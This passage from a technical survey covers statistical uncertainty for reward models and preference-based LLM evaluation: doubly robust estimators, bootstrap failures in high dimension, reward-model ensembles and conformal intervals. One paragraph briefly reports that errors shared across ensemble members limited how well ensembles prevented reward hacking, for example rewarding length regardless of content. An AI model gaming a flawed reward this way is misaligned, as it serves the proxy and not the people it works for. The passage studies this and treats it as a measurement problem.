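Averages avoid most of this difficulty. Let μ(x) be the probability that people prefer system A's answer to system B's on prompt x, and let the target be

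θ = E[F(μ(X))],

for a known function F. With F(μ) = μ the target is A's win rate, and with F(μ) = log(μ/(1 − μ)) it is the average reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model. The obvious estimate is the plug-in: train a network μ̂ and average F(μ̂) over the prompts. Any systematic error in the network passes straight into this average, and more prompts do not remove it.

The remedy is to use the human labels a second time, to measure the network's error. Let S be 1 if annotators judged the prompt and 0 if not, π(x) the probability that they judge it, and Y their choice (1 for A, 0 for B). The corrected estimate is the average over all prompts of

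ψ = F(μ̂(X)) + (S/π̂(X)) · F′(μ̂(X)) · (Y − μ̂(X)).

The second part is the network's residual, weighted more heavily for prompts that are rarely labeled and multiplied by how strongly μ affects the target. At the true μ and π, the difference ψ − θ is the influence function, which measures how much one observation shifts the estimate. By the central limit theorem, an interval for θ is the mean of ψ plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of ψ divided by √n. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) reviews estimators of this kind, and *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) is the standard reference for combining them with machine learning.

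### Why first-order errors cancel

Fix a prompt and treat μ̂ and π̂ as given functions. If the choice to label a prompt does not depend on the preference itself, the expected value of ψ on that prompt is

F(μ̂) + (π/π̂) F′(μ̂)(μ − μ̂).

A Taylor expansion of the target around μ̂ gives

F(μ) = F(μ̂) + F′(μ̂)(μ − μ̂) + ½F″(μ*)(μ − μ̂)²,

with μ* somewhere between μ̂ and μ. Subtract the second line from the first and average over prompts:

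bias = E[ ((π − π̂)/π̂) F′(μ̂)(μ − μ̂) ] − ½ E[ F″(μ*)(μ − μ̂)² ].

Both remaining terms are second-order in the errors. The first is the product of the errors in π̂ and μ̂, and the second is the square of the error in μ̂.

For example, suppose people prefer A 90% of the time for every prompt, so the true reward difference is 2.197, but the network predicts 85%. The plug-in estimate is 1.735, an error of 0.463. The correction adds 0.05/(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.392, which reduces the error to 0.070. If the network predicts 89%, the plug-in error is 0.106 and the corrected error is 0.004. Reducing the network's prediction error from 5 percentage points to 1 therefore reduces the corrected estimate's error by a factor of about sixteen.

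The interval is valid if the bias is much smaller than the standard error, which is of order n^(−1/2). Squared errors are small enough if the errors themselves shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.063 at n = 62,000. This requirement is far weaker than the n^(−1/2) accuracy of a classical model. In the term that multiplies two errors, one error can be larger if the other is small enough. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) calls this property rate double-robustness.

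A reward network's error may still shrink too slowly. The standard nonparametric rate is faster than n^(−1/4) only if 2b is greater than d, so with b = 2 the reward could depend on at most three features. With 20 dimensions, the typical error is 0.40 instead of the required 0.063. The theory therefore applies to an average reward difference only if the function is much smoother, or its intrinsic dimension much lower, than the earlier example assumed.

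For a win rate it needs neither, because F is a straight line, so F″ is zero and only the product of the two errors remains. If the developer chose at random which prompts to label, π is known and the product is also zero. The estimate is then unbiased however poor the network is, and a better network only narrows the interval. If π is unknown, a correct μ̂ or a correct π̂ is enough to remove the bias, which is why statisticians call such estimates doubly robust.

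### Keeping the network away from its own labels

The derivation treated μ̂ as a fixed function, but μ̂ depends on the labels used in the correction if the developer also trained it on them. An overparameterized network that fits its training data almost perfectly has residuals near zero on that data, so the correction would be close to zero when it is most needed.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a network on four, computes ψ on the fifth, and repeats the process with each of the other parts held out in turn. Each residual then comes from a label that was not used to train its network. The argument does not depend on whether the likelihood has a maximum, whether the Fisher information is singular or which seed the developer used, because these affect the interval only through the accuracy of the predictions. Cross-fitting with five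 parts requires five training runs instead of one.

### Ranking language models

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to leaderboards. Its framework covers several ways of turning preferences into a ranking: the Borda score, which is a system's average chance of beating the others; a Bradley-Terry score that is still defined when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong; and rank centrality, which is the share of time a user would spend on each system if they kept switching between systems according to these preferences.

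They generated artificial preferences with five prompt features and three outcomes (win, loss and tie), fitted boosted decision trees, and compared the plug-in estimate with the corrected estimate built from the same trees. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 100 runs.

| Score | Estimate | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Plug-in | 17% | 20% | 15% |
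| Borda | Corrected | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bradley-Terry | Plug-in | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Corrected | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | Plug-in | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | Corrected | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The correction also cut the estimation error by about half or more. The Bradley-Terry intervals have somewhat low coverage, which the remainder term may explain, because log-odds curve steeply when preferences are lopsided, while the Borda score is linear. With only 100 runs, each figure has a margin of error of several points. The experiment also used few features and no neural network, so it is stronger evidence for the correction than for any particular reward model.

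Frauen and colleagues then analysed 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The dataset covers 20 systems. The plug-in and corrected scores were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If each prompt has one comparison, a pair has about 174 prompts on average, and its residuals get weights of around 190. Frauen and colleagues warn that rarely compared pairs can make the estimate unstable.

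This procedure can use an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge as another input to μ̂. This makes the estimate more precise if the judge is good, and need not bias it even if the judge is poor. Frauen and colleagues also derive which pairs to label on a limited budget, favouring those on which people disagree and which affect the score most. In their test, this reduced the mean squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random labelling, but the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped.

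### The average reward of best-of-N

A policy's value, the average true reward of the answers it returns, is another such average. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate it for best-of-N from logged data with one answer and one observed reward per prompt. The correction needs the probability of each logged answer under best-of-N divided by its probability under the original model. Both are unavailable when a developer can only draw samples from the model, but their ratio is simple. If a share G of the model's answers score below the logged one and there are no ties, the ratio is

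N · G^(N−1),

because any of the N draws could be that answer and the other N − 1 must all score lower. A pool of extra samples for the same prompt is enough to estimate this without bias.

In simulations with a deliberately inaccurate reward predictor, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time at N = 8 and 94.0% at N = 256, while the plug-in intervals never did. The corrected interval was almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8 because the formula for the ratio concentrates the weight on a few answers. At N = 256, the top 1.2% of answers receive about 95% of the total weight, so only about twelve of 1,000 logged answers carry most of the information. The guarantee also assumes that the developer built the scoring model and the reward predictor without the logged data.

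### Training a reward model with the same correction

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the idea during training. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), has two models. The primary one is an ordinary reward model with parameters θ. The auxiliary one, trained beforehand, predicts preferences more flexibly and need not assign a reward to each answer. The training loss for θ is

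loss on the human label − loss the auxiliary model expects for that pair + loss it expects for new pairs.

The developer draws the new pairs of answers from the reference policy, the language model that produced the original answers. If that policy is known, the last two terms cancel on average, so the auxiliary model can be wrong without shifting the target.

The gain depends on misspecification. If the primary model is correct, the expected gradient at the true θ is zero for every pair, and all the noise comes from the annotators' choices, which extra pairs cannot reduce. If the model is wrong, the expected gradient differs from pair to pair, so the estimate also depends on which pairs happened to be in the dataset. Extra pairs average out that part of the noise, and Ye and colleagues prove that the variance falls if the auxiliary model is accurate and the remainder is small. The estimate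 still converges to the pseudo-true parameter, the best approximation the model allows, so VRPO makes the estimate more stable without correcting the misspecification. The remainder in the proof is of order (p/n)^(3/2), where p is the number of parameters. With 113,000 weights per comparison, that is about 38 million, so the theorem does not guarantee lower variance for a fully trained network.

The method did well in practice. Most of the experiments apply the corrected loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a film-review task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, the highest possible average reward was 1. Ye and colleagues obtained about 0.95 when both the auxiliary model and the reference policy were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and less than 0.8 when neither was.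 On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers to those of standard DPO 78% to 81% of the time, and to those of the strongest of nine competitors 53% to 64% of the time. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task where the reference policy was only approximately right. All these results measure the quality of the trained language models, not the variance of θ̂ or the coverage of an interval.

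The term "doubly robust" can refer to different guarantees. For VRPO, Ye and colleagues prove that either a correct reference policy or a correct auxiliary model is enough only if the primary reward model is also correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related algorithm that is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

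### The reward of a single answer

Suppose annotators compare systems A and B on 62,000 prompts and prefer A on 60% of them. The 95% interval for A's win rate is 60% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. This result is compatible with A having a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, in which case each reward difference is 0.405. It is also compatible with A being certain to win on 60% of the prompts and certain to lose on the rest, in which case no prompt has a finite reward difference. The interval for the average is valid in both cases and does not show which one holds.

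A developer can ask about a narrower average, such as the win rate on medical questions. If these make up 1% of the prompts, only 620 labels are relevant and the margin grows to about 4 points. With six labels, the margin would be 39 points and the normal approximation would no longer be reliable. One prompt with one vote gives a single residual, so the network's error can't be separated from the annotator's noise. An average over a share q of the prompts gives each relevant residual a weight of 1/q, which grows without limit as the group narrows to a single point. The reward of one answer therefore has no influence function of the usual kind, and Kennedy treats such targets separately, among extensions and open problems. The cautious best-of-N rule needs a lower bound for each candidate answer, and an interval for an average doesn't provide one.

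## The view that resampling and ensembles should replace formulas

To estimate the uncertainty of one answer's score, a developer can train the reward model many times under slightly different conditions and measure how much the score varies. This method doesn't use the Fisher information matrix, so it can be used even when that matrix is singular. Each run repeats the whole training procedure with a new random seed and applies the stopping rule again, so the spread of scores includes the randomness of training.

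Refitting also works when some of the theorem's assumptions fail. Comparisons from one ranking are correlated, but a developer can keep them together by resampling whole prompts. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the inverse Fisher information no longer gives the variance of the estimate, but refits on resampled comparisons still reflect the actual variation in the data.

### Two ways to resample

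Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. Ideally, a statistician would measure an estimate's variability by collecting many new datasets and refitting the model to each. The bootstrap draws these datasets from an estimate of the true distribution instead. The pairs bootstrap uses the observed data as that estimate ("pairs" here means inputs with their labels):

1. Draw n comparisons from the n observed ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
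2. Refit the model and record the reward difference of interest.
3. Repeat this, typically 1,000 times, and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

When one answer in a single pair wins 60 of 100 votes, the resamples have 50 and 69 wins at those percentiles. The resulting interval is 0 to 0.800, almost the same as the Wald interval of 0.005 to 0.806.

The residual bootstrap relies more on the model. It applies to numerical labels y = x·β + ε, where x is a vector of inputs, β the coefficients and ε random error:

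1. Fit β̂ and compute the residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·β̂.
2. Keep every xᵢ, draw new errors εᵢ* from the centred residuals, and form new labels yᵢ* = xᵢ·β̂ + εᵢ*.
3. Refit to the new labels, repeat, and take percentiles as before.

For a reward model, the closest equivalent to resampling residuals is to simulate new votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities, because votes have no residuals that can be moved from one comparison to another.

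### Opposite errors when there are many features

In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2015) tested both methods on least squares in conditions that should have suited them, with a correct model, independent normal errors, and a single coefficient as the target. For each ratio p/n, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 observations and drew 1,000 resamples from each. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with normal inputs, and the width of the pairs intervals relative to the correct width. In the last column, each input vector is also multiplied by a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution.

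| p/n | Coverage, residual | Coverage, pairs | Width of pairs interval, normal inputs | Width of pairs interval, varying lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 96.7% | 1.15 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 100% | 1.74 | 3.64 |

The residual bootstrap intervals become too narrow, and the pairs bootstrap intervals become too wide to detect most real effects. A developer who tried both would get very different intervals and could not tell from the data alone which were closer to the correct width.

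### Why resampled residuals are too small

A least-squares fit moves towards each observation that it uses, so the residuals are smaller than the true errors. The exact relation is

eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ) ẽᵢ.

Here ẽᵢ is the error in predicting observation i from a fit that leaves it out, and hᵢ measures how much the observation affects its own fitted value. The hᵢ add up to p, so they average p/n. The residuals have variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), where σ² is the variance of the true errors, so the bootstrap estimate of a coefficient's variance is 1 − p/n times the true variance. A nominal 95% interval then covers the truth with the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ±1.96√(1 − p/n). This probability is 93.7%, 89.9% and 83.4% at the three larger ratios in the table, close to the simulated coverage.

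Dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) solves the problem for least squares. For other loss functions, the relation becomes

eᵢ + c ψ(eᵢ) ≈ ẽᵢ,

where ψ is the derivative of the loss and c doesn't shrink to zero when p/n stays fixed. This has the same form as the equation T + λσ(T) = Q₂ that Sur and Candès use for logistic regression. Because it is not linear, no rescaling of the residuals recovers the distribution of the true errors. El Karoui and Purdom instead resample the leave-one-out errors ẽᵢ, rescaled to the right variance. With two other loss functions, the resulting intervals had coverage between 94.6% and 97.4%.

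Simulated votes have a related defect. They are too predictable when p/n is not small, because the fitted probabilities they are drawn from are overconfident. The resized parametric bootstrap for generalised linear models therefore shrinks the estimate before simulating.

### Why resampled pairs vary too much

A resample of n observations contains about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the original ones. With 500 observations and 250 coefficients, each refit estimates the 250 coefficients from about 316 distinct observations. If the ratio of coefficients to observations exceeds 0.63, the refit has no unique solution.

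El Karoui and Purdom derive the size of the error for least squares with normal inputs. Let W be the number of times an observation appears in a resample, which is approximately Poisson with mean 1, and let κ = p/n. With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, p times the true variance of a coefficient tends to

σ² κ/(1 − κ),

while p times the average bootstrap variance tends to

σ² [ κ / (1 − κ − E[1/(1 + cW)²]) − 1/(1 − κ) ], where c solves E[1/(1 + cW)] = 1 − κ.

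The ratio of the second expression to the first is 1.03 at κ = 0.1, 1.32 at κ = 0.3 and 2.91 at κ = 0.5. The median ratios in the simulations were 1.04, 1.33 and 2.81. The jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, overestimates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − κ).

The two smaller reward heads considered earlier have aspect ratios of 0.06 and 0.13, where the formula predicts an error of only a few percent. The results are less reassuring in the last column of the earlier table, where feature differences vary in length, as they probably do in a reward model. Logistic regression also has no finite maximum when some w ranks every pair correctly. This depends only on the distinct pairs, and a resample contains about 63% of them, so the largest aspect ratio at which refits have a finite maximum is 63% of the original fit's limit. At a signal strength of γ² = 5, it falls from about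 0.33 to 0.21. Even below that limit, each refit inflates scores that the original fit had already inflated, so percentile intervals include the inflation twice.

This theory requires p to be below n, so it doesn't cover a fully trained network, but a simple case shows how resampling can fail. In the earlier example of a pair with a single vote, 60% of people prefer the first answer. If the vote is for the first answer, a resample can contain that vote any number of times, including zero, but never a vote for the second. With a training time of 100 and a starting difference of zero, the percentile interval runs from 0 to about 5.7, which includes the true difference of 0.405. If the vote is for the second answer, the interval runs from about −5.7 to 0 and excludes the true difference. The interval's coverage is therefore 60%, however many resamples the developer draws.

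### Attempted repairs

One remedy is to make the resamples less variable. El Karoui and Purdom replace the weights W with 1 − a + aW and solve for the value of a that gives the right variance. In simulations this brought coverage to between 93.9% and 94.9%. However, the right value depends on the distribution of the inputs, and small errors in a have a large effect on the variance. At κ = 0.5, using a = 0.95 instead of 0.92 makes the variance about 30% too large.

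Jiang, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap*, adjust the size of the resample instead, drawing m observations rather than n. A larger m keeps the refits closer to the original estimate, so their algorithm searches for the m at which the spread of the refits matches the uncertainty implied by the model, as measured by the distribution of the loss. The method doesn't rely on a limit in n, but it assumes the model is correct and usually requires simulation to find the distribution of the loss.

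Penalised fits offer a partial exception to the failure of the residual bootstrap. Lopes (2016), in *A Residual Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Regression with Near Low-Rank Designs*, studies inputs that lie close to a space of much lower dimension, so that the eigenvalues of their covariance fall off as a power law. A ridge penalty then prevents most of the overfitting, and the residuals resemble the true errors even when p is comparable to n. After rescaling to unit variance, the squared distance between the true and bootstrap distributions is at most

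(squared distance between the error and residual distributions)/σ² + (bias)²/variance.

Language-model features are highly correlated, so they may meet the condition on the inputs. The second term is harder to control because the bias depends on the unknown coefficients. A weaker penalty reduces the bias but widens the interval. Lopes therefore allows two penalties, one for computing residuals and another for the estimate.

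The newest proposal, *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Liang and Ma, 2026), samples from a generative model instead of resampling the observed data. Liang and Ma train a diffusion model on the observed inputs and labels together. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. They then generate n new observations from it, refit by least squares and repeat. Because the observations are new, they avoid the duplicates and gaps that distort the pairs bootstrap.

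They ran simulations with n = 500, 1,000 datasets per setting and 1,000 resamples per dataset. The table gives the average estimated variance divided by the theoretical variance, for normal errors.

| p/n | Pairs, normal inputs | Diffusion, normal inputs | Pairs, exponential lengths | Diffusion, exponential lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.81 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 2.78 | 1.29 |
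| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.01 | 12.98 | 0.73 |

The variance is almost exactly right for normal inputs. For inputs of varying length, the diffusion bootstrap is much better than the pairs bootstrap at high ratios but worse at 0.1, the ratio closest to those of real reward heads.

Coverage did not always match what the variances would predict. With exponential lengths and p/n = 0.5, the variance was 27% too small, which should make a 95% interval miss the true coefficient about 9% of the time, but the intervals missed it only 0.2% of the time. This may be because the true coefficients in these simulations were all zero. A diffusion model that learned only part of the fitted relation between inputs and label would centre its intervals near zero, so they would contain the true value only by coincidence. Simulations with nonzero coefficients would test this.

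Liang and Ma prove that the variance ratio converges to one under strong assumptions. The linear model must be correct with normal errors. The inputs must have a smooth density whose logarithm curves downwards in every direction, and the eigenvalues of their covariance must stay away from zero. The diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density (the score) must become accurate at every noise level. They show that some estimator achieves this for several structured families of distributions, with an error of order (log p)/n, but they don't show that an ordinary trained network does.

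Generated data can look right on average and still give a bootstrap variance that is far too large. Liang and Ma describe a generator for a regression with one input that is correct except with probability 1/n², when it produces inputs shrunk almost to zero. A standard measure of the distance between its output and the true distribution goes to zero, yet the bootstrap variance exceeds the true variance by a factor of at least n^(2n). This happens because a resample containing only shrunken inputs, though extremely rare, gives an enormous coefficient.

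For a reward head, the method would have to generate thousands of correlated features together with a vote, and neither the theorem nor the simulations cover that case. The theory also treats the diffusion model as fixed given the data, so it leaves out the randomness of training that model.

### Three sources of error

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, divide a network's error according to where it comes from. A similar division works for reward models. Let r̂ be the reward difference estimated by one training run, r̄ its average over all seeds with the data held fixed, m the average of r̄ over all datasets of the same size, and r the true difference. Then

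r̂ − r = (r̂ − r̄) + (r̄ − m) + (m − r).

The three parts are training randomness, sampling error in the data, and a bias b that all runs share. (Huang and colleagues use the limit with infinite data in place of m.) Write S for the average variance across seeds and V for the variance of r̄ across datasets. The average of M networks trained on the same data with different seeds has a mean squared error of

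V + S/M + b².

Averaging removes training randomness but doesn't change the other two parts. The variance among those networks estimates S alone. If each network is also trained on its own bootstrap sample, the variance among them estimates V + S, provided that the bootstrap reproduces V. Neither variance includes b, because an error common to all members adds the same function to each member's scores and doesn't change the differences between them.

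The effect on coverage can be large. Suppose V = 0.16, S = 0.09 and a developer averages ten networks trained on all the data. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of 0.41 around the shared bias. The table compares three ways of building a 95% interval around the average, assuming normal errors and exact estimates of the spread.

| Standard error based on | Half-width | Coverage if b = 0 | Coverage if b = 0.8 |
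|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across seeds, divided by √10 | 0.19 | 35% | 6% |
| Spread across seeds | 0.59 | 85% | 30% |
| Spread across resamples and seeds | 0.98 | 98% | 67% |

Dividing the spread across seeds by √10 gives the right standard error for the average over infinitely many seeds, but only on this one dataset. The full spread has better coverage only because it happens to be wider, and it could be far too wide or too narrow with a different ratio of S to V.

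To estimate V separately, a developer could train several seeds on each of many resamples. Fifty resamples with five seeds each would take 250 training runs.

### Cancelling training noise with a second network

Huang and colleagues avoid most of these runs with a method for wide networks in the lazy regime. For numerical labels y, the earlier formula for such a network's score is

r̂(x) = r₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + nμI)⁻¹ (y − r₀).

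The seed enters only through the initial network r₀. Its average over seeds is zero under a common way of choosing initial weights. Now train a second network from the same initial weights with every label set to zero. It ends at

r₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + nμI)⁻¹ r₀.

Subtracting this from the first network leaves k(x)ᵀ(K + nμI)⁻¹y, which is exactly the average over infinitely many seeds.

A case with one training point shows the cancellation. Suppose its label is 1, its kernel value is 1 with itself and 0.5 with a new input, and there is no penalty. If the initial network outputs 0.4 at the training point and 0.2 at the new input, training moves the new input's score to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the zero-label network ends at 0, a difference of 0.5. With another seed, the initial outputs might be −0.6 and 0.3, and the two networks end at 1.1 and 0.6, which also differ by 0.5.

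The experiments agree closely with the variance formula. With 16 inputs and 512 training examples, a single network had a mean squared error of 0.00419 and the corrected network had 0.00160, so training noise accounted for 0.00259. For an average of two networks, the formula predicts an error of 0.00290, and the measured value was 0.00287. For an average of five, it predicts 0.00212, and the measured value was 0.00205.

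To capture sampling error, Huang and colleagues combine the correction with a "cheap bootstrap". Let ψ be the corrected prediction from the full data and ψ₁*, …, ψ_R* the corrected predictions from R resamples. The interval is

ψ ± t √( (1/R) Σ (ψⱼ* − ψ)² ),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with R degrees of freedom. For large samples, the error of ψ and each deviation ψⱼ* − ψ behave like independent normal variables with the same variance. Their ratio therefore has a known distribution even if R = 1.

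One resample requires four training runs, because each corrected prediction takes two networks. But t is then 12.7, which makes the interval on average about five times as wide as it would be with a known standard error. The interval is on average about 33% wider than with a known standard error when there are four resamples (ten runs), and about 11% wider when there are ten (22 runs). For large datasets, Huang and colleagues also propose splitting the data into batches and computing a t interval from the batch predictions.

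They tested both methods on artificial data with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 examples, checking a single test point over 100 repetitions. Across the settings, nominal 95% intervals from the cheap bootstrap covered the true value in 97% to 100% of repetitions, and intervals from batches in 95% to 99%. Coverage for a method based on dropout, which switches off random hidden units, ranged from 86% to 99%.

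These are good results on an easy problem. The true function was a sum of sines over a range where each sine is nearly a straight line. The label noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, whereas human votes are extremely noisy. The networks also had 32 hidden units per layer for every training example. At that ratio, 62,000 comparisons would require about two million units per layer.

The theory also assumes squared-error loss and full-batch training until the weights stop changing. A reward model uses logistic loss and usually makes one pass through the data in small batches. It starts from a pretrained network, so subtracting a second run would at best remove the noise from the new head's initial weights, not the effect of data order or the pretraining seed. Finally, the interval covers the prediction the method would reach with infinite data. Huang and colleagues treat the gap between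 that prediction and the true function as negligible for wide networks. In a reward model, this would mean ignoring any error that more comparisons do not remove.

### How developers build reward-model ensembles

For most reward-model ensembles, developers simply train several members and use the standard deviation of their scores to measure uncertainty. The designs differ mainly in how much of the network the members share. The table gives the number of weights to train for ten members of an 8-billion-weight model, with rank-16 adapters on 128 matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096.

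| Design | What differs between members | Weights to train |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Everything, from the pretraining seed onwards | 80 billion, after ten pretraining runs |
| Full fine-tuning | Initial head and order of the comparisons | 80 billion |
| Low-rank adapters | Initial adapters and order of the comparisons | 168 million |
| Several heads | Initial weights of each head | 41,000 |
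| Dropout | Units switched off when scoring an answer | 8 billion, in one run |

Each design can also train every member on its own bootstrap sample. Otherwise, the spread among members does not include sampling error, and fully trained linear heads on shared frozen features would all make the same predictions.

A penalty that pulls each head towards its own random initial weights gives the disagreement a clearer meaning. For a loss that is roughly quadratic, the spread between heads in direction j is the initial spread multiplied by

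μ / (eⱼ + μ),

where μ is the strength of the penalty and eⱼ measures how much information the comparisons give about that direction. With μ = 0.001, the heads keep 1% of their initial spread where eⱼ = 0.1 and 91% where eⱼ = 0.0001. They disagree where the data are uninformative, as a measure of uncertainty should. But the size of the disagreement is proportional to the initial spread, which the developer chose, so it needs calibration before it can serve as a standard error.

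Dropout needs only one training run, after which the network can produce any number of different scores for the same answer. The spread of these scores also depends on the share of units switched off. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an eightfold increase in data narrowed the cheap bootstrap intervals by a factor of about 2.8 for every number of inputs, as expected if width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The dropout intervals narrowed by factors between 2.0 and 3.2.

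### Whether disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022) reported early evidence against this view in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned an ensemble from one pretrained language model, giving each member its own bootstrap sample and its own initialization of the final layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was only weakly correlated with its error. Using the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random.

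The low correlation is weaker evidence against the ensemble than it seems, because even a perfect standard deviation predicts the typical size of an error, not the size of a particular one. If errors are normal and their true standard deviations vary by 30% around the mean, the correlation between standard deviation and absolute error is only about 0.36. The ensemble's failure to choose useful comparisons is stronger evidence against it, because that task only requires identifying groups of comparisons with larger errors on average.

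Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. An error in the shared pretrained features is part of b, so resampling or reseeding the later stages cannot reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues later varied the pretraining seed as well and found that this produced more disagreement than varying the fine-tuning seed alone. Separate pretraining thus moves part of the shared error into the measured spread, but few developers can afford it.

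Ensembles do not reveal every error in a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found error patterns that every member of an ensemble shared, even with different pretraining seeds, and these limited how well ensembles prevented reward hacking. Members trained on the same preference data learn the same accidental patterns in it. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers regardless of content, every member would reward length, and the members would agree closely on a score that is too high. To detect such an error, a developer needs new human judgements of answers that are long but poor or short but good.

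## The view that intervals should be calibrated on held-out comparisons

A developer can use new human judgements to build the intervals, as well as to expose errors that an ensemble's members share. The developer sets aside human labels not used in training, measures how far the scores differ from them, and makes the intervals wide enough to cover most of those differences. This method can be applied however the scores were produced, because it uses only the network's outputs and assumes nothing about its weights.

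The usual method is conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one.

### An interval from nine ratings

Suppose a reward model predicts the rating, from 1 to 5, that a person will give an answer, and the developer wants 80% intervals. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, has four steps:

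1. Set aside some rated answers that the model never saw in training, here nine.
2. Compute the size of each prediction error and sort the results, for example 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9.
3. Take the error in position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, rounding up if necessary. Here it is 1.1.
4. Report every new prediction plus or minus this number. A predicted rating of 3.4 gets the interval 2.3 to 4.5.

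If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The interval contains the rating if that error is one of the eight smallest, which has probability 8/10. With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where the upper limit assumes no ties. The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that the guarantee holds even for a very poor model and a small sample. A poor model gets wide intervals, and with fewer than nine calibration examples a 90% interval is unbounded.

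The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a nominal 90% procedure, the standard deviation of true coverage across sets is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration examples and about 1 point with 1,000.

The intervals can vary in width. The developer can divide each calibration error by an existing measure of uncertainty u(x), such as the spread of an ensemble or the standard deviation from a Laplace head, before sorting. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus q·u(x), where q is set from the held-out data instead of fixed at 1.96 as in classical theory. If u(x) is pure noise, coverage still holds, but the widths are uninformative.

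### What the interval covers

This is a prediction interval for the next person's rating, so it includes disagreement among raters, which more data do not reduce. If ratings are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.8, even a perfect reward model needs an interval of plus or minus 1.3 for 90% coverage. A valid prediction set also does not have to contain the average. If 92% of people give an answer a 5 and the rest give it a 1, the set {5} covers 92% of ratings but excludes the average rating of 4.68.

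Coverage is also an average over prompts. Intervals that always succeed on everyday questions and always fail on medical ones have 90% coverage if medical questions make up a tenth of the prompts. Calibrating separately on each group of prompts gives each group its own guarantee, but requires enough labels for every group. This approach cannot extend to individual prompts. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) recounts earlier proofs that no method with finite intervals can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution.

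### Measured coverage for ratings

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods on language models that judge text by predicting human ratings. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 30 times. With GPT-4o mini as judge and 1,600 rated summaries, the intervals from the method they found best balanced covered 89% to 91% of the human ratings, close to the nominal 90%. The intervals' average width ranged from 0.7 points for consistency to 2.6 for coherence.

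The same method covered only 84% to 86% on four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each. Conformalised quantile regression, which starts from a model's estimates of a low and a high percentile, covered 95% to 97%. However, its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans only 4 points. Extending the ends of an interval to the nearest possible rating raised coverage for every method of this kind.

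Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples caused the shortfall, and they show that coverage rises with the size of the calibration set. However, a small calibration set should make coverage more variable, not lower on average. Randomly splitting a fixed dataset guarantees exchangeability, so average coverage should be at least 90% at any calibration set size. An average of 85% over 30 splits is too low to be due to chance. The procedure must have violated the theorem's conditions, perhaps by fitting a quantile model and calibrating it on the same ratings.

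### A reward model that predicts quantiles

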